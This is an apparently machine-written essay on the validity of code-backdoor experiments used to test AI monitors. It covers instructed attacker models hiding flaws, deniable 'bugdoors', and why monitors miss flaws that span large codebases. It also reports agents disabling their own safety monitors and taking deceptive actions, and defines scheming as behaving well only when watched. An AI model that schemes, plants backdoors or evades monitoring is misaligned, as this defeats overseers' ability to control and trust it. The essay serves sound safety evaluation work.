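# What code-backdoor experiments show about real scheming models

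## What the experiments measure and what they are used to claim

A code-backdoor experiment tests how well a safeguard protects software from the AI model that writes it. Researchers give a language model programming problems and tell it to hide a deliberate flaw, called a backdoor, in its solutions. The safeguard is usually another model that reads the code and rates how suspicious it looks, sometimes with help from human reviewers. The researchers count how many of the flawed programs get past the safeguard.

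Suppose the safeguard stopped most of the backdoors. The model wrote them because people told it to, but the underlying concern is a model that attacks without being told to and has good reason to hide it. Whether a good score is evidence that the safeguard would stop such a model depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with that score.

### A run, step by step

The problems are typically short, like those in programming contests. Each has a paragraph describing what a function should do and a set of tests that a correct solution passes. A red team, which designs the attack and tries to make the safeguard fail, writes instructions for the attacking model, called the directed attacker. For each problem, this model submits a program and an exploit input, on which the program is meant to fail. The researchers run the program and count it as a backdoor if it passes the ordinary tests but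 gives a wrong output on the exploit input. Researchers like this narrow definition because a computer can check it, but it leaves out much of what a security engineer would worry about.

The researchers test the safeguard on a mix of backdoored programs and honest solutions. They include honest solutions because a safeguard that flagged every program would catch every backdoor but be useless. They first set a limit on false alarms, or on how many programs a human can check, and then measure the miss rate, which is the share of attacks the safeguard fails to stop. As a made-up example, if the safeguard fails to flag 8 of 200 backdoored programs, the miss rate is 4%.

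METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has run a similar test on AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by taking many actions in a row. According to its *February 2026 progress report*, METR gave the agents a second task to carry out alongside an ordinary one, and another model reviewed their actions and flagged any agent that seemed to be doing something extra. METR then measured how detection accuracy varied with the relative strength of the two models. The second task need not be a backdoor, but as in the backdoor experiments, people tell a model to misbehave and then check whether a safeguard detects it.

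### Why a stand-in does the attacking

The behaviour people fear is usually called scheming. OpenAI, in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), described it as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda. More precisely, a scheming model behaves as intended when it believes people are watching or testing it, and covertly pursues its own aims when it believes they are not. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, lists three components of scheming on its page *All Science Papers*: having goals other than those the developer intended, pursuing them consistently across many situations, and knowing enough about its own circumstances, including whether it is being evaluated, to act on that knowledge.

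Nobody has a confirmed scheming model to test. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had no evidence its deployed models could suddenly begin significantly harmful scheming. A month later, in the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that the worry is about future models that pursue coherent goals across contexts, and that "current models don't really do this". His team therefore measured covert actions, such as strategic lies and omissions within a short task, as an easier substitute.

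Models have changed a good deal in the year since, and the more recent evidence is messier, though it has not produced a confirmed case either. In a risk report that METR (2026) reviewed in March, Anthropic stated that it had found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals in its model Claude Opus 4.6. By June, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents on hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the task or appear to finish it, but outside artificial scenarios METR knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. In October OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had switched off or weakened their own monitoring during internal coding jobs. According to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, OpenAI could not yet tell whether the agents had followed their instructions overzealously or had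 a tendency to evade monitoring. These reports show plenty of misbehaviour but do not demonstrate a settled hidden aim behind it. The lack of a demonstration is less reassuring than it would be for most faults, because a competent schemer would look the same from outside.

Even a laboratory that had a scheming model, perhaps without knowing it, could not learn much by giving it the programming problems. If the model recognised the test, it would write clean code, and the safeguard would have no backdoor to catch. OpenAI found that covert behaviour became less common when researchers added thoughts about being evaluated to a model's reasoning, and more common when they removed such thoughts.

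Telling the model to attack produces hundreds of attacks on demand. It also fits the sensible engineering view that a safeguard which holds against a model doing its best to break it should hold whatever the model's goals are. But these experiments don't measure propensity, which is how often a model attacks when nobody has told it to. Some researchers instead train a model organism, a model deliberately made to show a bad behaviour so that they can study it, though this has its own difficulties.

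Critics of scheming research often complain that experimenters blur the line between scheming and instruction following. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares the field with earlier attempts to teach apes language, and argues that the same behaviour may be either one, depending on an unstated theory of what drives the model. Code-backdoor experiments avoid this complaint in one respect, because the attack is openly designed as instruction following. But a reader who forgets this may mistake the measured result for a fact about models that scheme.

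### Four uses of one number

People use the same miss rate in at least four ways, and some require much more of the experiment to hold in the real world than others do.

The least demanding use of these experiments is to show that an attack is possible. One backdoor that gets past a reviewer refutes the claim that the reviewer catches everything, regardless of who asked for the backdoor or why. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects criticisms of scheming experiments, including that the scenarios correspond poorly to real environments and that a prompted model shows capability rather than propensity. The criticism about propensity doesn't apply here, because showing that an attack is possible involves no claim about propensity. The criticism about environments has some force, because an attack that works on a contest problem may have no counterpart in a real codebase. If the red team finds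 no successful attack, that doesn't show that none exists, since the team may have been unimaginative.

Ranking two safeguards requires more, although the absolute numbers can be wrong as long as the order is right. If a scheming model were three times as hard to catch as the directed attacker under both safeguards, a company would still choose correctly between them. It could choose wrongly if one safeguard lost much more of its effectiveness against the scheming model, for instance because it had relied on some clumsy habit of the directed attacker. This can happen even if both safeguards are given the same test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which deals with attack success rates in AI red teaming, argues that using the same measurement procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. A red team that spent a month designing an attack against safeguard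 A and then reused it against safeguard B would learn little about which is better, even though it followed the same procedure for both.

Chance can also change a ranking. With 8 misses in 200 attacks, the usual 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 2% to about 8%, so a rival with 5 misses in 200 is not clearly better. Bean and colleagues examined 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

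A third use is to estimate a failure rate, such as "this safeguard will miss about 4% of backdoors." This requires the size of an effect, as well as its direction, to hold outside the experiment, and the size often doesn't. OpenAI's work on scheming is an example, although it concerns a training method and not a code reviewer. In tests built by Apollo Research and OpenAI, the training cut covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in the model o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, a reduction of roughly thirtyfold. On a set of conversations representative of real use, deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a little more than half. OpenAI warns that the figures are not directly comparable because it measured them by different methods, and says that it does not fully understand the gap. Both results showed a reduction, but the test results would not have justified promising users a thirtyfold improvement.

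Finally, developers and evaluators want to use the experiments to bound the worst case, which is the use that matters most for a decision to deploy. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* argues that a model that fails its tests of reasoning about its own situation and about oversight very likely cannot scheme successfully in deployment. For a code-backdoor experiment, the corresponding claim would be that the miss rate for a scheming model is no higher than the one measured. This requires the directed attacker to be at least as dangerous as a scheming model, but not to resemble one. Although this condition is weaker than resemblance, it is hard to check for an attacker nobody has yet encountered.

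In 2026, a METR researcher worked for some weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Taken as a bound on what models could do, that result is alarming, but the researcher was plainly stronger than the model they stood in for. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models do their hard thinking in text that a monitor can read, so METR concluded that disabling or fooling the monitors would be very hard for them. METR argued for this adjustment from human to model rather than measuring it. Most uses of a directed attacker need a similar argument, and many reports of a miss rate do not include one.

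### Kinds of validity

Methodologists have names for the ways in which a correct measurement can fail to support a claim. The names come from the social sciences, and it helps that validity, in this vocabulary, never belongs to an experiment as such. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, treat it as a property of the inferences people draw, so that one experiment may support one inference and not another. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the same idea as a formula:

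$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

A measurement supports an inference only together with certain assumptions. The recommended procedure is to state the intended inference, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. The four uses above all start from the same measurement, a 4% miss rate, but each draws a different inference and needs more assumptions than the one before.

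Internal validity asks whether the safeguard really caused the result. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, write the effect of a treatment as

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing) \mid \psi]$$

where $a$ is the treatment, $\varnothing$ its absence, $y$ the outcome and $\psi$ everything the researchers hold fixed. They have the training of models in mind, so that $\psi$ is a training recipe, but the formula fits a safeguard just as well. Let $y$ be the share of attempts that end in a working, undetected backdoor. Say that 60 of 100 attempts succeed with no safeguard and 5 succeed with one. The effect is 0.05 − 0.60, a fall of 55 percentage points. A headline that the safeguard "stopped 95%" would credit it with 40 attempts that the attacker had bungled by itself. Researchers can guard against this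 inside the laboratory, by running the attack without the safeguard or by counting only backdoors that they have verified, and for that reason internal validity is the least of the worries here.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what the claim is about. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces the concept to psychological testing, where people wanted tests for things that nobody can verify directly, such as personality. "Resistance to backdoors" is also a construct. If an experiment counts only programs that go wrong on an exploit input the attacker can name, it measures resistance to that kind of backdoor, and a claim about backdoors in general needs an argument that the two are correlated. Repeating the experiment does not help, because a test can return the same score every time while systematically leaving out part of what it is supposed to cover, a point that *EvalSafetyGap*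 makes about benchmarks in general.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for attackers, safeguards, outcomes and settings other than those tested. Findley and colleagues divide it into generalizability, which concerns inference from a sample to the population it came from, and transportability, which concerns inference to a different population and is usually harder. A researcher who tests 200 attacks from a directed attacker can use ordinary statistics to generalize to the miss rate on that attacker's next 200. Using the same tests to predict the miss rate against a scheming model requires transportability, because the directed attacker is not a sample from a population of scheming models.

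König and colleagues discuss a situation that looks similar, in which researchers experiment on a small model because they cannot afford to experiment on a very large one. They conclude that small-scale experiments alone can never show that a result holds at the larger scale, so someone has to check it there. Checking a large model is expensive but possible, whereas researchers so far have no scheming model to check their results against.

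Four dimensions of external validity recur in this literature: populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. Each has a counterpart in the code-backdoor experiment.

| Dimension | Counterpart | In the experiment | In real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | The attacker | A model that attacks because a red team instructs it to | A model with aims of its own that nobody told to attack |
| Treatment | The safeguard | One monitor or review procedure, as the researchers set it up | The same safeguard as a company runs it, among other checks and under cost pressure |
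| Outcome | The definition of a backdoor | A wrong output on an exploit input the attacker can name | Any flaw that lets somebody do damage |
| Context | The coding task | Short, self-contained problems with tests | Large codebases, long jobs and many contributors |

Findley and colleagues would also consider time and mechanisms. Time matters more in this field than in most because a miss rate is measured for one attacker and one monitor, and developers replace both within months. The mechanism matters because a safeguard may succeed for a reason that does not hold elsewhere.

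The outcome row overlaps with construct validity, partly because construct and external validity were a single concept until Cook and Campbell separated them in 1979. A narrow definition of a backdoor is a problem of construct validity if the claim is about backdoors in general, and of external validity if the claim is that a result for one kind of flaw holds for another. The label matters little as long as someone asks whether the result supports the claim.

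Researchers sometimes know whether a substitute makes the result too high or too low. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research. To find out how much a model leaks about its training data, researchers often train a finished model on some private text for several rounds, because redoing the original training would cost too much. But models memorise text that is repeated in training, so these experiments tend to exaggerate the leakage. A reader who knows this can still use the result as a probable overestimate.

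### The quantity measured and the quantity wanted

The experiment measures a conditional probability. Written out, it is

$$m = P(\text{missed} \mid \text{attack by this directed attacker, this safeguard, this definition, these tasks})$$

A company that lets a model write its software wants to know something else: how much harm to expect if the model schemes, and how likely it is that it does. As a rough decomposition,

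$$\text{expected harm} \approx P(\text{scheming}) \times N \times m^{*} \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of attacks a scheming model would make over some period, $m^{*}$ is the miss rate against those attacks in real use, and $h$ is the average harm of an attack that gets through. The formula flatters the problem, since a scheming model could choose its moments and the factors would then depend on one another. But it shows how much of the wanted quantity lies outside the experiment. The red team has fixed $P(\text{scheming})$ and $N$ by giving an order. Nobody has measured $h$. What remains is $m$, in the hope that it says something about $m^{*}$.

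METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* similarly sorts its evidence about AI agents inside AI companies into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed, given safeguards). A miss rate is evidence about opportunity and, because it partly reflects the attacker's skill, a little about means, but it is not evidence about motive.

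Even an exact value for $m^{*}$ would not settle how likely a backdoor is to get through, because that also depends on how the company responds to alarms. Suppose the miss rate is 4% and a model makes up to twenty attacks, each with the same independent chance of getting through. If the company fixes each flagged program and keeps using the model for all twenty attacks, the chance that at least one backdoor gets through is about 56%. If the company withdraws the model at the first alarm, the model can succeed only if its first attack goes unnoticed, so the chance is 4%.

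Between $m$ and $m^{*}$ lie the differences that a reader has to check one at a time, asking of each whether it makes the experiment overstate the threat or understate it:

- The experiment counts one kind of flaw. Real harm may come from kinds it leaves out, or from flaws that nobody planted at all.
- Contest problems are small. A large codebase gives an attacker more places to hide something, and also more ways to break something and give itself away.
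- The directed attacker may be less able than a scheming model, if it is an older model or half-hearted about the order. It may also be better placed, if the red team has told it things about the safeguard that a model in real use would have to find out.
- A model under orders attacks when it is told to. A scheming model would decide for itself whether, when and how often to attack, and might wait for a case in which it expected to succeed.

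## What counts as a backdoor and what the count leaves out

To score a safeguard, researchers must first decide which submitted programs contain a backdoor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used the narrow definition in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a study of how well weaker AI models can oversee stronger ones. They took 225 programming contest problems in Python, each with a correct solution, and told the attacking model to alter the solution.

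To write the definition in symbols, let $f$ be the submitted program, $f^{*}$ a correct solution, $T$ the set of ordinary tests and $x$ the exploit input. The program contains a backdoor if

$$f(t) = f^{*}(t) \ \text{ for every } t \in T, \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x) \neq f^{*}(x)$$

where the attacker has to name $x$. Two research groups with the same programs and the same inputs will get the same count, because they only have to run the code and compare the outputs. Nobody has to judge what the author of a program intended, which is often the hardest question about a suspicious piece of code.

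The rule also keeps the attacker from claiming flaws that do not work. In the experiment by Engels and colleagues, models at every level of ability often failed to produce a working backdoor, so the researchers let each one try up to five times per problem. Checking whether a backdoor works makes it possible to split the attacker's success into two factors:

$$P(\text{attacker wins}) = P(\text{backdoor works}) \times P(\text{missed} \mid \text{backdoor works})$$

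More capable models won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. The reviewing model was no more likely to miss a working backdoor if a stronger model had written it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a weak attacker produces a working backdoor on 20% of problems and a strong one on 60%, and that the reviewer misses half of the working backdoors in both cases. The weak attacker then wins 10% of the time and the strong one 30%. If no one checked whether the backdoors worked, a reader might conclude that the stronger model was three times as good at hiding its flaws. Engels and colleagues count a problem as a win for the reviewer if the attacker never produces a working backdoor, and the miss rate in their work is the share of working backdoors that the reviewer misses.

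### What security engineers mean by a backdoor

*ROSA*, a software security paper by Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025), defines a code-level backdoor as a hidden feature of a program that gives undue privileges or access to people who know a particular input. Its example is a doctored version of sudo, a Unix tool that runs a command with another user's rights after checking a password. The doctored version always accepts one fixed password, whoever types it. Both this definition and the narrow one involve an input that only some people know, but the narrow one requires only a wrong output, whereas *ROSA*'s requires that the person who knows the input gains something they should not have.

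In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon (2018) divide a backdoor into four parts: an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state. One of their cases is a D-Link router that let people change its settings without a password. The input source was the network connection, and the trigger was a check for a particular string in the text a browser sends to identify itself. The payload skipped the password check and led to the privileged state, in which the router treated the visitor as a legitimate user. They argue that a backdoor needs all four parts to function. A backdoored contest program has an input source and a trigger, but the trigger only changes an answer, and there is no privileged state.

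Security engineers usually include intent in the definition as well. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposed a three-part test: a backdoor subverts the purposes that its maker disclosed to the computer's owner, runs without the owner's consent, and can be controlled by someone undisclosed. A secret maintenance password in a router meets all three conditions, but an ordinary vulnerability does not, however dangerous it is. Zdziarski notes that a maker could leave a mechanism vulnerable on purpose, but that this is hard to show.

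### Backdoors that look like mistakes

GitHub's report *Securing the world's software* (2020) calls a deliberate flaw of this kind a bugdoor, meaning a backdoor disguised as a bug that is hard to spot and convenient to exploit. If someone finds it, whoever planted it can say it was an accident.

Thomas and Francillon explain the difficulty by comparing what the developer planned, what the program does, and what the user expects. An intentional backdoor is in the plan and the program, but not in the user's expectations. An accidental vulnerability is only in the program. A deniable backdoor is in the program too, but an outsider cannot establish whether it was in the plan. They conclude that, on technical grounds alone, a deniable backdoor is indistinguishable from an accidental vulnerability.

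Investigators look for evidence of intent outside the flaw. A project's history may show who added the code and when, as it did after a failed attempt to backdoor the Linux kernel in 2003. GitHub regards a hijacked account as the most blatant sign. These clues help less against an AI model whose normal job is writing code. It has legitimate access, and the history will only confirm that it made the change. Its written reasoning may reveal more, if the company keeps it and the model was candid in it.

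Without such evidence, a company that finds a flaw has good reason to presume it was a mistake. GitHub examined a random sample of 521 advisories, which are public notices of vulnerabilities in software packages, and found that 17% concerned explicitly malicious behaviour. Those cases were mostly in little-used packages and accounted for just 0.2% of the alerts GitHub sent to developers. The figures date from 2020 and count only recognised malice, so they may understate the share of deliberate flaws. But they help explain why a well-made bugdoor would rarely lead to an accusation.

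In an experiment, the researchers know which programs they told a model to sabotage, so they don't have to judge whether a flaw is an attack. They can also score a subtle backdoor disguised as a bug and a crude hard-coded exception by the same rule. This makes measurement easier, but the experiment never tests whether anyone could recognise the sabotage as deliberate.

### Flaws without a wrong output

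The narrow definition leaves out some serious flaws. It assumes that there is a single program, that somebody knows the right output for every input, and that the harm appears as a wrong output.

In a made-up hospital system, one function takes a staff member's name and a patient record number and returns whether that person may read the record. Its specification requires the code that calls it to first confirm that the requester is who they claim to be. The function correctly applies the hospital's rules for every name and record. But the page for printing a summary passes along whatever name arrives with the request, without confirming it. A stranger who enters a doctor's name can therefore print the records of that doctor's patients.

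A tester could try every possible input to the function without seeing a wrong output. The printing page may also look fine, since it calls the access check before it prints anything. The flaw exists only in the combination of the two, so to notice it, a reviewer has to read the function's specification alongside the code that calls it, and these may have been written by different people.

The narrow definition could cover the hospital case if it were applied to the whole system. The exploit input would then be a request that someone else makes in a doctor's name, and the wrong output would be the printed record. This works if somebody has written down how the whole system should respond to such a request. Contest problems come with a complete specification of one small program, but in a large system the rule that the caller broke may appear only in a comment or in a developer's memory. Engels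 and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that real attacks span several files, exploit helper functions, or interact subtly with the interfaces between programs.

Sometimes the flaw is in the specification. If a design calls for a four-digit code to reset a password and sets no limit on guesses, a program can follow the design perfectly and still let in anyone willing to try ten thousand codes. In the notation above, $f = f^{*}$ for every input. Wysopal and Eng (2007), in *Static Detection of Application Backdoors*, list cryptographic backdoors as a separate type and describe them as a designed weakness for a particular key or message. In a contest problem, people have written the specification and the attacking model cannot change it. A model that drafts the design as well as the code could put the weakness in the design.

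A program can also return the right answer but leak a secret through a side channel, such as the time it takes to compute that answer. Thomas and Francillon admit that a deliberate leak of this kind would be difficult to capture even in their model of backdoors, which is much broader than the narrow definition.

The count also leaves out backdoors in code that the reviewer never reads. GitHub estimates that in most applications 80% or more of the code comes from dependencies, which are packages written by others that a project relies on. A reviewer may see a new dependency only as a name and a version number. If an attacker has compromised the package, or tampers with the finished software after the review, the program that runs differs from the one the reviewer approved. Neither can happen in the experiment, because the contest programs are self-contained.

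Finally, work can be worse than it should be without containing any particular error. Suppose a company asks a model to find out whether a new training method makes other models safer. The model might choose a comparison that makes the method look better than it is, or report a borderline result with too much confidence. Each choice could be defensible, but together they could lead the company to the wrong conclusion. This sabotage doesn't require anyone to send an exploit input, because the harm occurs when people believe the result. Researchers could measure it only by comparing the work with what a competent and honest worker would have produced, and different competent workers would produce different work.

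### Wrong outputs that harm nobody

The narrow definition also counts flaws that a security engineer would dismiss. A contest program that prints 17 instead of 18 on one input harms nobody. To do damage with a similar flaw in real software, an attacker would need the code to run somewhere that matters, a way to get the exploit input to it, and something to gain from the wrong result.

Getting the input to the flawed code may be the hardest part for an AI model. A human attacker can usually send a request to a public server. A model that wrote part of the server's code during a coding job may have no connection to the server once the server is running, and would then need an accomplice or another copy of itself to send the input. Even then, another part of the system might reject or change the input before it reached the flawed code.

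In ordinary security work, suspicious code can also turn out not to be an exploitable bug or a backdoor. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) note in *Not In My Git Yard* that memory bugs in C programs are common but often not exploitable. While collecting real backdoors for *ROSA*, Kokkonis and colleagues examined a TRENDnet device whose software contained fixed login details, which looked like a typical backdoor. They left it out after finding that the details were there only to handle the case where a user had set an empty name and password.

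Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a safeguard misses 4% of narrow backdoors and that an attacker could exploit one in ten of those. Then only 0.4% of the attempts can lead to harm. In the earlier decomposition of expected harm, the backdoors that can't be exploited lower $h$, the average harm of an attack that gets through, but don't change the miss rate. One in ten would be the proportion if the flaws were placed at random, though. A competent attacker would prefer places where a flaw was useful, so the reduction in $h$ should be smaller for a scheming model, and nobody knows by how much.

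### How the documented cases fit

Known attacks give some idea of whether the narrow definition describes real backdoors. In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis and colleagues distinguish three ways attackers have put backdoors into open-source software.

One route is a malicious commit (a commit is a recorded change to a project's code). In 2021 attackers broke into the server that held the code of PHP, a programming language used for websites, and committed a backdoor. They could have run commands on any server using the altered code by sending it a web request with a secret value in one field. The backdoor was discovered before it reached an official release.

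Attackers can also leave the project's code unchanged and infect the packages that users download. In 2010 and 2011, attackers broke into the servers that distributed vsFTPd and ProFTPD, two file-transfer programs, and infected the packages, which remained available for several days. In vsFTPd, anyone who logged in with a username containing ":)" got a command line with full control of the machine.

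The remaining route goes through a dependency. In 2024 attackers infiltrated XZ Utils, a data-compression package that thousands of projects include. Their backdoor became active only when OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, used the package. It then weakened OpenSSH's check on who was logging in. People discovered it because of performance anomalies. Kokkonis and colleagues attribute the discovery of all these attacks to both manual inspection and chance.

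| Case | Route | Exploit input | Fit with the narrow definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP, 2021 | Malicious commit | A web request with a secret value in one field | Fits, and a reviewer of code changes could have seen it |
| vsFTPd and ProFTPD, 2010–2011 | Infected release package | A username containing ":)"; a secret command | Fits the downloaded program, but a reviewer of code changes would not have seen it |
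| XZ Utils, 2024 | Compromised dependency | A message signed with the attackers' private key | Fits the package and OpenSSH together, but not the package alone |

In each case, and in the four router backdoors in the *ROSA* collection, the attacker could name an exploit input. Thomas and Francillon analysed eleven real backdoors, including some of these, and found an explicit trigger in all of them. So the narrow definition captures an important feature of known backdoors, provided that "output" includes what a program does, such as opening a command line, as well as what it prints.

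The narrow definition even has an advantage over some tests built from real cases. Kokkonis and colleagues had to leave XZ Utils out of the *ROSA* collection because their method looks for backdoors by trying huge numbers of inputs, and no amount of trying would produce a message signed with the attackers' private key. Under the narrow definition, the attacker hands over the exploit input, so researchers could have included a backdoor of this type.

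The known cases fit the definition, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are the ones that people found and recognised as deliberate. None of Thomas and Francillon's eleven cases was deniable. The only deniable backdoor they describe is one that academics built into the web server Nginx as a demonstration. A successful bugdoor would appear in the records as an ordinary vulnerability, if it appeared at all, and GitHub reports that vulnerabilities often go undetected for more than four years. The absence of bugdoors from such a collection is therefore weak evidence about how often people plant them, and even weaker evidence about what a scheming model would plant.

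The experiment is also limited to one route by which a backdoor can reach users. It resembles the PHP case, in which someone changes a project's code and a reviewer has the chance to read the change. A low miss rate in reviewing such changes would not have protected the people who downloaded vsFTPd, because that backdoor reached them by a different route.

### Which way each error points

Leaving out kinds of flaw tends to make the threat look smaller than it is. Suppose there are several kinds, and let $w_k$ be the share of a scheming model's attacks that are of kind $k$ and $m_k$ the miss rate for that kind. Then the miss rate in real use is

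$$m^{*} = \sum_k w_k \, m_k$$

The experiment measures the miss rate $m_k$ only for flaws that give a wrong output on a named input. Suppose this rate is 4%, the miss rate for all other kinds is 30%, and the model divides its attacks equally between the measured kind and the others. The overall miss rate is then 17%. If the model knew which kind was harder to catch and could choose freely, it would use only that kind, and the rate would be 30%. Such a model can always use the measured kind, so its miss rate is never below the measured 4%. A model that had to guess could do worse if it chose a kind that the safeguard catches easily.

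Counting harmless wrong outputs, by contrast, inflates the estimate of harm, because it treats every missed puzzle error as a successful attack. Its effect on the miss rate is less clear. A backdoor that gives someone access must contain code that does so, and a reviewer may notice that code. When Kokkonis and colleagues ran their detection tool on the infected release of vsFTPd, it reduced 1,407 lines of differences from the previous release to seven suspicious ones, which were enough to show that the program was opening a command line to the network. A flaw that only changes a number needs no such code, so contest backdoors might be harder to catch than those that give access. But Engels and colleagues report that their backdoors were often obvious to humans, because the backdoors only had to pass automated tests. Such easily spotted backdoors would make the safeguard look better than it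 is. These observations concern different code and reviewers, and they do not show which effect is larger.

Because the experiment ignores intent, it overstates how much an alarm helps. As in the earlier example of twenty attacks, a backdoor is far more likely to get through if the company only fixes each flagged program than if it withdraws the model at the first alarm. A company can justify withdrawing a model that it has caught planting a backdoor, but if the flaw looks like an ordinary mistake, the company will probably fix it and give the model its next task. The experiment would count that flaw as a success for the safeguard, even though the model could try again.

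## From small coding problems to large codebases

How often a safeguard misses a backdoor depends on both the backdoor and the program around it. In code-backdoor experiments, that program is usually a solution to a contest problem, but most of the software people want to protect is in production repositories.

### A contest problem beside a repository

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected 10,000 programming problems from websites where people practise and compete (*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, 2021). The descriptions average 293 words and contain everything a solver needs to know, and the solutions average 18 lines. In one problem, the program must count the substrings of a string of digits that are even numbers. An eight-line program passes all 18 tests for that problem.

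Closure Compiler, which rewrites JavaScript programs to load and run faster, had about 90,000 lines of code when Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied it for *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* That is 5,000 times the length of the average APPS solution, not counting comments and blank lines.

| | Problem in APPS | Closure Compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the code | 18 lines on average | About 90,000 lines |
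| Specification | One self-contained description | Spread over documentation, comments, tests and what the developers remember |
| Tests | About 21 on average in the test half of the set, sometimes only 2 | 7,927 |
| Dependencies | At most some common Python modules | Packages that other people write and update |
| Authors | Usually one | Many, over years |
| Later changes | None | Frequent, including 316 that developers had marked as bug fixes |

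The description of an APPS problem specifies the correct output, but functions in ordinary projects often come with much less explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues compare APPS with a collection of Java functions described only by their developers' comments, which average 14.7 words and often leave out part of what the function should do. One reads "Convert mixed case to underscores." A reviewer would have to guess how that function should handle a name with two capitals in a row.

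APPS has roughly one test for every line of a solution, while Closure Compiler has one for every eleven lines of code. The comparison is rough because a single test in a large project can check many things, and neither ratio guarantees thorough testing. Hendrycks and colleagues examined an early language model's solutions to 12 APPS problems that had only two tests each. All 12 programs had passed their tests, but 8 were wrong. Nobody had told the model to sabotage them, yet each would count as a backdoor under the narrow definition if someone supplied an input on which it failed. Problems with so few tests are a small part of the set, but researchers who use such a set still need to check that their honest solutions are correct. Otherwise, when a safeguard correctly flags a faulty solution, they will record a false alarm.

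Tests in large projects also miss faults. Just and colleagues compared pairs of test collections for programs with a real fault. In each pair, one collection missed the fault, and the other caught it because the developers had added or strengthened a single test. In 258 of the 480 pairs, this change did not increase the share of the code that the tests ran, so the older tests had already run the same code without exposing the fault.

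### More places to hide a flaw, and more ways for it to fail

A reviewer sees the whole program in a contest problem, but in a repository usually reads only one change and some of the code around it, which is often too little to judge whether the code is safe.

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, describe a function that divides a quantity into as many parts as the calling code asks for. The function crashes if it is asked for zero parts, but there is no vulnerability if every caller rules out zero first. Someone who reads only the function therefore cannot tell whether it is vulnerable.

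To find out how common this is, Risse and colleagues took 300 functions labelled as vulnerable in three widely used datasets. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours reviewing them. They concluded that 151 of the functions really were the source of a vulnerability, but that a reader could not have established this from the function alone in any of the 151 cases. Most cases depended on what another function did or on the values that callers passed in.

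The 100% figure partly reflects a rule the researchers adopted. When developers could have fixed a flaw either in a function or in the code that called it, the researchers attributed it to the function, and whether a missing check in a function is dangerous depends on its callers. The functions also came from C and C++ projects, where many flaws involve memory errors that Python mostly prevents. A different rule or language might well produce some self-contained cases, but it is unlikely to remove the problem, because large programs in any language divide responsibility for checks among their parts. Risse and colleagues also cite a study by Li and colleagues in which about a quarter of vulnerabilities showed up in a different function from the one developers had fixed.

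The miss rate measured in a code-backdoor experiment on contest problems is probably too low for large codebases. Contest problems test whether a reviewer can find a flaw when all the relevant code is in front of it. They don't test whether it would look for relevant code elsewhere or recognise that code when it found it.

The same dependence on context also makes the attacker's task harder. Risse and colleagues found that functions labelled as secure would often be vulnerable if other code called them differently. Many changes that look dangerous in isolation are therefore harmless because of a check elsewhere in the program. An attacker who removes a safety check from an 18-line program can see the effect at once. In a repository, the attacker has to understand the calling code, keep thousands of tests passing and avoid breaking anything colleagues would notice.

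A backdoor in a repository must also keep working until somebody uses it. Developers rewrite functions, change the inputs to them and update dependencies, often without suspecting that anything is wrong. If, to take a made-up figure, there is a 3% chance each month that someone's edit disables the flaw, it has a 69% chance of still working after a year and 48% after two. In a contest problem, the researchers run the exploit input straight away, so a fragile flaw counts as much as a durable one. It is unclear how much this protects real software. GitHub's finding that vulnerabilities often go undetected for more than four years suggests that many flaws survive a lot of editing.

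A larger codebase should therefore lower the chance that a backdoor works and raise the chance that a reviewer misses a working one. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that on contest problems 60% of backdoors work and the reviewer misses 10% of those, while in a repository 15% work and the reviewer misses 40%. The attacker succeeds 6% of the time in both settings, so the overall success rate doesn't show that the reviewer is four times as likely to miss a working backdoor in the repository. If a more capable attacker could make 60% of its backdoors work there, it would succeed 24% of the time.

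Researchers still have a practical reason to use small problems. In real repositories, even identifying which code is flawed takes expert work. Roughly half of the functions labelled as vulnerable in the datasets that Risse and colleagues checked were mislabelled, usually because the people who compiled the datasets had treated every function changed in a security fix as vulnerable. Developers often change other functions at the same time.

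### Planted flaws as a yardstick

Planting flaws in real software is one way to get a realistic program with a known flaw. *HyperPUT* (Felici, Pozzi and Furia, 2024) classifies tests of bug-finding tools by where the program came from and, separately, by where the bug came from. A bug is organic if it arose in the program's ordinary development. A flaw planted in a real repository may not resemble an organic one.

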